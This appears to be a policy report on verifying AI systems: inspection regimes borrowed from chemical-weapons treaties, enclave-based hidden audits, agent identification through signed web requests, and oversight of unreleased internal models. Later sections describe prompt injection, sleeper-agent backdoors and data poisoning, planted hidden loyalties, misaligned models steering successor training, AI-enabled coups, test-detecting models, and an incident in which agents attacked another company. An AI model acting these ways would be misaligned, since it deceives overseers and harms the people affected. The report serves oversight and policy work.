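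A company may have recipes or equipment that it doesn't want inspectors to see. The treaty's answer is managed access. According to the treaty text published by the OPCW, the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering equipment and logging off computers
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether a chemical on the treaty's lists is present
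- letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter, instead of opening all of them
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of a site

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It could, for instance, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to conceal a breach of the treaty.

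OPCW inspectors have to start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The inspected state can ask them to leave confidential information out of their report, but the OPCW decides whether to do so. The report must also assess how much access the inspectors received and whether it was enough. AI evaluators currently have to negotiate these rights in each contract.

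The rules were drafted for challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another of a violation, but they also apply to routine visits to ordinary chemical plants. At least 12 hours before challenge inspectors enter the country, the accused state learns which site they want to see. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.

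That delay is tolerable at a factory because a chemical reactor is hard to move, but an employee could carry a model's weights out on a few hard drives or delete them. A similar rule for data centres would need a much shorter delay, or records that staff could not alter.

### How the inspections have worked

OPCW (2026) reports that its inspectors completed all 200 industry inspections required for 2025, in 39 countries. Of these, 130 were at general chemical plants rather than plants that handle listed chemicals.

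The treaty allows few inspections of the general plants. Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites it declares, up to a maximum of 20, and this limit also covers plants making the least sensitive listed chemicals. A country with 200 sites in these two groups would receive at most 13 inspections a year, so an average site could go about 15 years between visits.

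The OPCW's early chemical sampling shows how protecting secrets can weaken a test. Between September 2006 and March 2008, inspectors analysed samples at 13 plants in 13 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008). A country could ask them to run the analyser in "blinded" mode, which compared a sample only with the OPCW's own database. In "open" mode, inspectors could also use commercial libraries to identify other chemicals.

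Only two of the 13 inspections used blinded mode. The OPCW took this as a sign that most of the countries no longer feared for their companies' secrets. Sampling added about €15,000 and two inspectors to each visit. The inspectors found no undeclared listed chemicals.

The sampling was limited, however. The OPCW had told countries in advance that it would sample only inside the declared plant, and it normally took no more than three samples. At one site, the OPCW's database had no data on three of the four listed chemicals that the plant had declared, so an analyser in blinded mode could not have recognised those three even if the company had hidden nothing.

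No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so the rules for these inspections had not been tested in a real dispute. States have instead asked for specially arranged missions, in Syria and elsewhere. The record therefore shows that companies and inspectors can cooperate routinely under managed access, but not that managed access would expose a government determined to cheat.

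The OPCW also has to protect what its inspectors learn. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. An agency that held AI developers' secrets would face the same danger of attack, so it should collect as few secrets as possible.

### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Negotiators spent six and a half years trying to add one, and by 2001 they had a 218-page draft that provided for declarations and visits to relevant sites. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in a speech reproduced in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

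One objection was that visits would endanger confidential business information. Mahley said a biology company's secrets include ordinary-looking facts. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of the company's market, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how it works so efficiently. Even if the company used every protection in the draft, it could not be sure what inspectors would infer from what they saw.

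He also thought using the protections could cause trouble. A company that covered its equipment might attract suspicion, and a competitor or hostile state could make a false accusation. The company might then be able to clear itself only at some cost to its business.

But Mahley's objections went well beyond secrecy. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, using recognisable equipment. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that the number kept changing.

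The Arms Control Association reported that he also declined to endorse further negotiations. Supporters of the draft hoped that visits would make a government less confident of hiding a weapons programme, and so less likely to start one, which was a more modest aim than catching every violator. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, call the rejection an error. Some observers thought the talks would have failed anyway, because other states were holding out for a weaker agreement.

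Training the largest AI models is more like making chemicals, since few sites can do it, while adapting or running a smaller model is more like biology, since many computers can do it. Mahley's worry about inference applies to both. An inspector who learned how many chips a company was using, and for how long, could estimate the size of a training run without seeing any code.

### Commitments, proofs and enclaves

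Cryptographic methods try to prevent such inferences by controlling exactly what the checker receives. Three of them are useful for AI.

A hash commitment lets a developer show later that a model has not changed, without publishing the model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find another file that produces the same string. If a developer publishes its model's hash in January, anyone who gets to examine the model in June can check that it is the same one. The hash reveals nothing about the weights unless somebody can guess them. For example, if a company had renamed a model that anyone can download, an outsider could hash the public copy and notice the match.

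A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while hiding the information that makes it true. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. He ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

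For an AI model, the statement might be "a model with this hash scored 12% on this test". Running a model involves a long series of additions and multiplications, and the proof shows that the developer did them all correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. They don't have to trust the developer's computers either, because the security comes from the mathematics.

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change it. The chip contains a secret key that nobody can extract. It uses this key to sign a statement of which software the enclave is running and what result it produced. The enclave runs the model much as an ordinary computer would, so it avoids most of the extra computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires, but everyone has to trust the company that made the chip.

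#### Early proposals

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit applied similar ideas to training, proposing that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. A developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the records explained the snapshots. ZkAudit (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a developer had trained a committed model on a committed dataset, and then to answer an auditor's questions about either. It kept the weights and data secret, but not the model's architecture. The demonstrations used image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than a frontier model.

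### One model, from commitment to customer

For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that uses enclaves to test a language model and then tie the result to the replies users receive. For example, a regulator might allow a model on the market only if it scores below 20% on a hidden test of whether it helps with cyberattacks. The developer wants to keep the weights secret from the auditor, who wants to keep the developer from seeing the questions.

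1. **Agreeing on the test.** The auditor and the regulator settle on the questions and the program that marks the answers. The developer sees neither.
2. **Opening the enclave.** The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement naming both. The developer and the auditor each check that the software is the version they expected, then use the key to send in their files. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
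3. **Committing and testing.** The enclave computes the hashes of the model and the test, runs the test and releases only the overall score, say 12%. A signed statement linking the two hashes to the score goes into a public log.
4. **Serving customers.** The developer loads its model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each customer receives a reply along with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the reply and the score.

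Releasing only a single number in the third step protects both sides, because it keeps the questions secret and prevents a malicious test program from copying out the weights disguised as a detailed result.

| Stage | What it proves | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The developer can't replace the model later without changing the hash | That the developer has submitted the model it really uses |
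| Hidden test | The committed model got this score on this test | The chip maker, the enclave's software, and the auditor's and regulator's choice of questions |
| Service | This reply came from the model that took the test | The chip maker again, and that somebody checks the signed statements |

A customer who received a dangerous answer could take the signed statement to the regulator as evidence that the test had missed something. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as an employee releasing the wrong version of a model.

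Relying on the chip maker is a serious weakness, because researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The signed statement identifies the software version, so people can reject versions they know are flawed. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on chips from several makers and letting each person decide which to trust. This makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, since a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves to steal the model and the questions.

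#### The same example with zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they make it harder to keep the test questions secret from the developer. The developer normally has to do the calculations itself, because only it may see the weights, so it needs the questions. The auditor could wait to hand over the questions until the developer had published its model's hash. The developer could then no longer change that model to suit the test, but it would already know the questions when it built its next model.

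Proving every reply to every customer would also take an enormous amount of computing. An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample of past replies. If the developer had secretly used a different model for 1% of all replies, checking 300 would reveal the substitution about 95% of the time.

### Measured costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They compressed its weights to four bits each so the model would fit in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the enclave with ordinary hardware.

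| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or pieces of words, per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics chip, mostly because these enclaves can't use a graphics chip. Encryption accounts for relatively little of the difference. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with the ordinary processor.

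The added expense and delay would be acceptable for a test but not for a commercial service. A test of one million tokens would cost about $58 and take a little over six days, compared with $1.20 and under an hour and a half on the graphics chip. But a customer would wait nearly three minutes for a 300-token reply, instead of a second and a half.

Some graphics chips now have their own enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues think these could reduce the overhead to about five times. As of June 2025, an enclave could not span several chips, which ruled out the largest models. The compressed Llama model takes up about four gigabytes, while Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, roughly a thousand times as much.

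Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use. Schnabl and colleagues say that a 2024 system for proving that a language model produced a given answer is orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

#### Compression and chance

Schnabl and colleagues get around the size limit by letting a developer test a compressed model and sell the full one. An enclave does the compression and certifies that the compressed model came from the full one, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In their results, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, partly because it had less room for text. If a test of dangerous abilities showed a similar gap, a full model that should have failed might pass.

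Chance also affects the score. Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed model a third time, on an ordinary machine with more processors, and it scored 48.6%. They attribute the differences between the three compressed runs to the randomness with which a model picks its words. If the limit were 50%, the same model would have been above it twice and below it once. A developer could exploit this by repeating a test until it got the result it wanted, so a regulator would have to fix the number of runs in advance or require every run to appear in the public log.

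### What a valid proof leaves out

All these methods apply only to models that the developer submits. A signed statement can show that a customer's reply came from the tested model, but it does not cover a different model that the developer uses internally or runs in an undeclared data centre. Managed access has the same limit, because inspectors normally visit plants that a state has declared.

A proof also can't make up for a poor test. If the questions about cyberattacks are too easy or cover the wrong skills, the enclave will still sign the result. Keeping the questions secret makes these flaws harder to notice, because the public sees a score and a hash but can't judge what the score means. The OPCW's incomplete database caused a similar problem, which inspectors discovered only because they knew which chemicals the plant had declared. Someone independent of the auditor, such as the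 regulator, therefore needs to read the questions and compare the results with other evidence.

An enclave also doesn't solve the problem of models that detect when they are being tested. An auditor on site might follow up a suspicion by looking through training records, but a program inside the enclave can't. New instructions or tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, so the hashes would have to cover them too. Any change would then require a new test, which would be expensive for a company that updates its product every week.

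Enclaves are most useful when both sides have a secret and the question has a short answer. The American government's classified cyber tests seem a good fit, but a realistic hacking test needs a model that can use tools and work through a long task on a simulated network. Schnabl and colleagues tried only fixed sets of prompts, on a model far smaller than any the government would want to examine.

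## Technical standards that make deployed AI systems identifiable

Enclaves and inspections work only on systems that somebody submits or declares. Some engineers are instead giving openly deployed AI agents identification that any website can check. If nearly all of these agents carried it, an agent without it would stand out.

Most technical standards for AI specify how a company should run its AI work or how systems from different makers can exchange data, not how to make deployed systems identifiable.

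| Kind of standard | Examples | What outsiders can learn | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001; the EU's harmonised standards | That a company has procedures for managing AI risks | Its models, its test results and where its systems are running |
| Interface | Model Context Protocol; Agent2Agent | Which requests a system accepts and what it returns | Weights, training data, code and often which model is in use |
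| Identification | Web Bot Auth; C2PA | Which service sent a request, or which program made a picture | The user, the purpose and the model's workings |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires a company to set policies for AI, assign responsibility for them, assess risks and keep reviewing the results. An outside firm can certify that the company does this. The certificate may reassure customers, but a website can't use it to determine whether a particular visitor is one of the company's AI agents.

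The EU's harmonised standards should turn the AI Act's general duties into technical requirements. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the matching duty. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Delay is a particular problem in AI because a fixed standard can go out of date within about a year, as Manheim and colleagues warn.

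### Why a shared interface can leave a model secret

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an AI agent use outside tools. Suppose an airline offers a flight-search tool. The airline's server sends the agent the tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs, such as two cities and a date. The agent fills in the inputs and receives a list of flights. This all happens without the airline seeing the agent's weights or instructions, or the agent's developer seeing the airline's code.

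Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, does much the same for two agents. One publishes a short description of the tasks it can do, and the other sends it a task and waits for the result.

An interface describes only what passes through it, so a developer can replace the model behind it without breaking any connected system. This suits companies that want to protect trade secrets. But a regulator could read an agent's full interface specification and still not know which model the agent runs on, how its developer trained it or whether it passed any safety test.

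C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a picture, video or other file. The record names the program that made the file and lists later edits. Because C2PA identifies content, it does not help identify an agent that books flights or logs in to a bank. The record is also easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot, so a picture without one may still have come from an AI system.

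### One signed visit

Websites currently recognise many automated visitors by their internet addresses and by the User-Agent, a line of text that gives the name of the visitor's software but is easy to fake. Web Bot Auth would add a cryptographic signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works and is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards. Meunier works for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

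Suppose a customer asks a company's shopping assistant to find a pair of running shoes, and the assistant visits an online shop.

1. **Publishing a key.** Before any visit, the company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own website.
2. **Signing the request.** The agent asks the shop for a page. It uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the shop's domain name and the address of the public key, and states when the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours.
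3. **Checking the signature.** The shop's server fetches the public key from that address and tests whether it matches the signature. It then saves a copy of the key for later visits.
4. **Logging the visit.** The server records the key's address along with the time and the page. The shop can allow, slow down or block requests linked to that address, as it already does with internet addresses.

The shop learns that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the message. It can also recognise the same party next time, even if the company has changed its keys, because the address stays the same.

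The shop learns much less about who is behind the visit. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The address might belong to a famous company or to someone who registered a domain yesterday, and an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. The shop also doesn't learn which customer sent the agent, what the customer asked for or which model the agent uses.

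A basic signature covers the shop's domain name but not the page. Someone who copied the signature could use it to request other pages from the same shop until it expired. An agent can prevent this by signing more of the request.

A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and expected rate of requests along with its keys. If an agent whose stated purpose was to compare prices began trying passwords on a shop's website, the shop could compare that purpose with its log.

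The operator could also check the shop's log against its own records. If a signed visit appeared only in the shop's log, someone might have stolen the operator's key or reused a signature, or one of the operator's agents might be running without its knowledge.

### What a missing signature reveals

Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website and 10 of them are covert. If none sign their requests, any given agent has a 1% chance of being covert. If 95% of the 990 legitimate agents sign and no covert agent does, about 50 legitimate agents remain unsigned, along with the 10 covert ones. About 17% of the unsigned agents are then covert.

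The website still hasn't identified a covert agent, but it has narrowed the search from 1,000 agents to about 60. Five in six of those are legitimate, so blocking them all would be harsh. The website could instead withhold a page until they provide a signature, which Web Bot Auth allows. Some of the legitimate agents would presumably comply.

The benefit depends heavily on how many legitimate agents sign:

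| Legitimate agents that sign | Unsigned agents, out of 1,000 | Share of unsigned agents that are covert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 505 | 2% |
| 80% | 208 | 5% |
| 95% | about 60 | 17% |
| 99% | about 20 | 50% |

Most of the gain comes when the last few legitimate agents sign. If 1% of all agents are illegitimate and none of them sign, their share of unsigned agents rises from 1% to 2% as the first half of legitimate agents sign, and from 17% to 50% as signing among legitimate agents rises from 95% to 99%.

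Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. That is a sensible rule while most requests are unsigned, but it would be false if nearly every legitimate agent signed. If 95% of legitimate agents signed and covert agents never did, a covert agent would be 20 times as likely as a legitimate one to be unsigned. A missing signature would then be evidence that an agent is covert, though far from proof.

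#### Stolen keys and human visitors

The example assumes that no covert agent can sign. If five of the ten had stolen keys, those five would pass as legitimate, and only about 9% of the unsigned agents would be covert. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove it from the published list, but websites may accept it until their saved copies of the list expire, which would take up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

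A covert operator can publish its own key at a new address, so it may not need to steal one. A website would then have to decide how much to trust an operator it had never dealt with.

Human visitors complicate the calculation because their browsers don't sign requests either. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, Cloudflare estimates that bots account for 51% of internet traffic. If 1,000 people visited the example website along with the 1,000 agents, and the site couldn't tell people from unsigned agents, only about 0.9% of its unsigned visitors would be covert agents. If no agents signed their requests, the figure would be 0.5%.

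Some companies sell tools for separating people from undeclared agents. The fraud-prevention firm Seon can recognise these agents by combining information about a visitor's device, internet address and behaviour, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. Such a tool would make the signatures more useful if it rarely mistook people for agents, but the article gives no error rate.

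Even perfect signing would reveal only agents that contact outside websites. A model that a company uses entirely on its own servers would not appear in those websites' logs.

### Adoption in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of what agents do, covering 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It relies on public documents and companies' replies and did not test the agents, so some companies may do more than they document.

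| Documented feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Supports A2A | 6 |
| Publishes a stable User-Agent and internet addresses for checking | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Can watermark the media it generates | 3 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed. In the earlier example, if only one legitimate agent in 30 signed, about 1% of unsigned agents would still be covert. But the Index counts products rather than visits, and a popular product could account for a large share of traffic.

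Interface standards have probably spread faster than identification standards because they help the companies that adopt them. An agent that can use more tools is easier to sell. Identification mostly helps websites, and may lead them to block the agent.

In *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Srinivasan (2026) says Amazon's main complaint in its dispute with the search company Perplexity is that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, identifies itself as ordinary Chrome. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity argues an assistant fetching a page for someone works like a human assistant. Perplexity uses this argument to justify ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator asks automated visitors to avoid some or all of its pages.

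Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that some of Google's agents have begun signing some of their requests. Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on the older checks. Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and the IETF may change it.

#### NIST's voluntary standards

The American government is encouraging identification without requiring it. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, offers voluntary guidelines, supports open protocols and funds research on how agents can prove their identity. That month, NIST also asked companies, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how they might identify agents on their systems and what information each agent should carry.

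*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles that more than 600 responses helped to shape. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. It should get as little access as possible, for the shortest possible time, and leave a record that it can't alter.

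Many agents fall short of this because they use a person's login. If an employee's agent logs in with the employee's password and deletes a file, the company's log records only the employee as the user who deleted it.

NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. It plans to demonstrate working systems and then publish a practical guide. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to identify outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. This limit matters for covert deployment because the project would help a company keep track of its own agents before it helped a website recognise a stranger's.

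#### Labelling laws in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that computers can detect.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put a hidden label naming the developer and the system in the images, video and audio the systems produce, and must offer a free tool for detecting it. An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

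These laws protect people who talk to an AI system or see what it has made. None expressly requires an agent to identify itself to a website's server. An agent could read thousands of pages under a false name without talking to anyone or publishing a picture.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default for 21 of the 30 agents in the Index. Companies that sell agents to other businesses generally left it to those businesses to tell their customers. The Index describes the end of 2025, before the main labelling duties took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging the laws but can't show how well developers have complied with them.

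### The costs of connecting and identifying agents

A common interface such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) saves work for everyone who uses it, including criminals. They can use it to connect a harmful agent to many services without writing separate code for each one.

Connections also make a legitimate agent more dangerous if someone hijacks it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Staufer and colleagues found reports of this weakness in two of the five browser agents they studied. A hijacked agent that can read only public pages may do little harm, but one with access to email and a bank account could do a great deal. Signing requests offers no protection, because the hijacked agent would still sign them as usual.

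#### Privacy

A website that can identify only an agent's operator can't single out one abusive customer. Cloudflare illustrates this with an imaginary assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. If one of them uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can stop that client only by banning Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

In November, Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed that websites ask for more identification as the risk rises. Their framework has four levels:

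- **Nothing.** The website can judge only the agent.
- **Session.** An identifier links the requests from one session, so the website can block that session alone.
- **Account.** A stable identifier links a user's requests across sessions.
- **Unique.** The user has one identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID.

The two higher levels make it easier to hold people responsible but also easier to track them. If someone's agent gave the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site, the three could combine their records. Meunier and Major partly avoid this problem by advising that signing keys represent a company or role rather than a person.

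Both companies also have a commercial interest in the plan. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, and Tools for Humanity's World ID is one of the identifiers a website could accept at the highest level.

#### Gatekeeping

A bot operator can use Web Bot Auth without anyone's permission by publishing a key on its own website. In practice, many websites let a few large intermediaries decide which bots to trust. Cloudflare lists more than 800 known bots and agents and advises most websites to allow those it has verified. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service, in which Akamai checks the signatures and its customers choose whether to allow, delay or block each kind of visitor.

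Cloudflare plans to tighten its requirements for verifying agents by making operators show how they deal with abusive users. This is a reasonable way to discourage abuse, but a student with a new agent can't afford a team to handle complaints as a large company can. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* concedes that some legitimate agents may already fall into the "unverified" category, which accounts for most bot activity.

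Websites may also use identification to keep out competitors. Srinivasan argues that online platforms want to control what customers see on the way to a purchase, and an outside shopping agent takes that control away. She adds that American computer-fraud law depends on whether a visitor got past a technical barrier, so merely ignoring a written policy may not break the law. A platform that blocked unapproved agents by checking signatures could therefore have a stronger legal case against an agent that got in anyway.

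Tools for Humanity says that Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase have already blocked agents. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare warns that if agents that follow the rules can't get access, people will switch to agents that break them. Fewer legitimate agents would then sign their requests, so a missing signature would be weaker evidence that an agent was hiding its identity.

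## AI systems running unseen inside the companies that build them

Every frontier model runs on its developer's servers before anyone outside can use it, and during that time it does not appear in other companies' logs. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that this period lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not be released to the public for months.

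Some of the delay before release is for safety testing, which few people object to. But developers also use unreleased models internally. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at leading companies. Selling a model that speeds up AI research also helps competitors with theirs, so the more useful a model is for research, the stronger the reason to keep it private. Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, and think companies may never release some important systems. However, developers also need revenue to pay for training, which gives them a reason to release models.

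### Why rules triggered by release come too late

Many checks on frontier AI begin when a developer prepares to release a model. California's SB 53 requires a public report at that point, and the White House's voluntary review gives officials access shortly before a wider release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the standards the government was negotiating with companies in July also concerned releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked in May for a mandatory security review before public release. Companies that failed the review would lose access to federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

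Suppose a developer uses a model for eight months to write code and produce training data for its successor, and the model is reviewed only when the developer releases it. If the reviewer finds a serious fault, the successor has already learned from eight months of the faulty model's work. If the developer never releases the model, nobody reviews it.

Existing rules partly cover internal use. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model in building others. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer must reveal about an internal model. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, goes further than the group's May letter. It counts internal use as deployment and applies the same safety standards to it.

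### Sabotage, secrecy and hidden loyalties

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research made an early and detailed case for regulating companies' internal use of AI in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They worry that a company might let a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, do AI research. The model could influence how the company trains and tests the next one, and the misalignment could grow over several generations while people checked less and less of the work. They also worry that a company's AI could speed up its research so much that the company gains enormous power before governments or the public notice.

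Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, argues in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy increases the risk both that AGI will be unsafe and that a few people will control it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at all intellectual work. If a company built it in secret, only the few safety researchers admitted to the project could judge whether to trust it. Outside scientists who might have spotted a mistake would not know there was anything to examine. A handful of executives, and perhaps some officials they had briefed, would control the system, and no one else could object.

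In arguing for a secret lead, Bostrom assumes that the developer might use the extra time for safety work. Kokotajlo replies that outsiders could not tell whether it did, or whether the work was any good. Openness may still alarm rivals, as in the race models, but a developer could avoid much of this alarm by confidentially informing a regulator and a wider group of experts.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers how AI could be deliberately abused to seize power. Anyone attempting this illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that obstacle. A leader might openly order AI systems to obey him, or use powerful AI capabilities that nobody else has.

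The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users or the law but secretly advance his interests. For example, he could train a research model to favour him, and the model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Very few people would need to know about it, and an army that later bought one of the successors would have no reason to suspect anything.

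Parts of this are technically possible. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. In another study, researchers manipulated a model's answers with as few as 100 corrupted training examples. Neither study shows that anyone has put a hidden loyalty into a commercial model, or that such a loyalty would last through several generations.

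Outside users sometimes catch cruder tampering, but a model used only inside a company has no outside users. In May 2025, users noticed xAI's chatbot Grok bringing up a political topic in unrelated conversations, and xAI then said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

### Why developers keep quiet

Developers have security reasons to say little about internal models, because details of safeguards could help an attacker bypass them. Thieves also want internal models most, since stealing a released model leaves them months behind.

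However, keeping a model secret is a weak defence if its access controls are poor. In July 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. They also note that outsiders can't check how well a company protects models they can't see, so they ask that companies disclose their security plans to the government.

The second reason is competition, because a description of how a company uses its models could reveal its working methods or suggest a new use to rivals. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish only a general summary of how they use the models and give the more sensitive details to trusted outsiders. They concede that this does not help a company that fears how those outsiders will react.

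Companies also say that their results are unfinished. An internal model may change every week, so a test score can be out of date before anyone publishes it. Investigations also take time. Three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it had given no date for publishing the details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full technical report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after the admission. A company that is still investigating has good reason to withhold conclusions about causes, but it can report that an incident happened before it knows why.

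### What developers would report, to whom and how often

Charnock and colleagues offer the most specific list of questions about internal models. It covers what the models can do, what the company uses them for, how it keeps them safe, and who may use them and for what. They recognise that answering everything would be a burden, so they would start with four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
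2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the system that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The public would get a general summary with some redactions, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

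Deciding what counts as significant is difficult. Charnock and colleagues discuss one suggestion, that a company report whenever a change undermines its safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough. If a company had argued that a model was harmless because it could not work unsupervised for more than an hour, a new version that could work for a day would require a new report. In a quarter without such a change, the company would only need to send a short confirmation. But the company itself would decide whether its argument still held, so it could delay reporting bad news.

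They prefer regular reports to an extra section in each model's release document. That document would naturally describe how older models helped build the new one, but it could leave out research or testing unrelated to that product.

ARI focuses on the use of internal models to automate AI research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that a framework from the group would give the federal government more information about how AI is used to develop new models. The system outlined in the group's August blueprint would apply to companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

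These companies would file confidential reports every quarter, plus another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI borrows this arrangement from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. The reports would rely on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. A company's own estimate of how many hours of researchers' time its AI had replaced would only supplement those figures.

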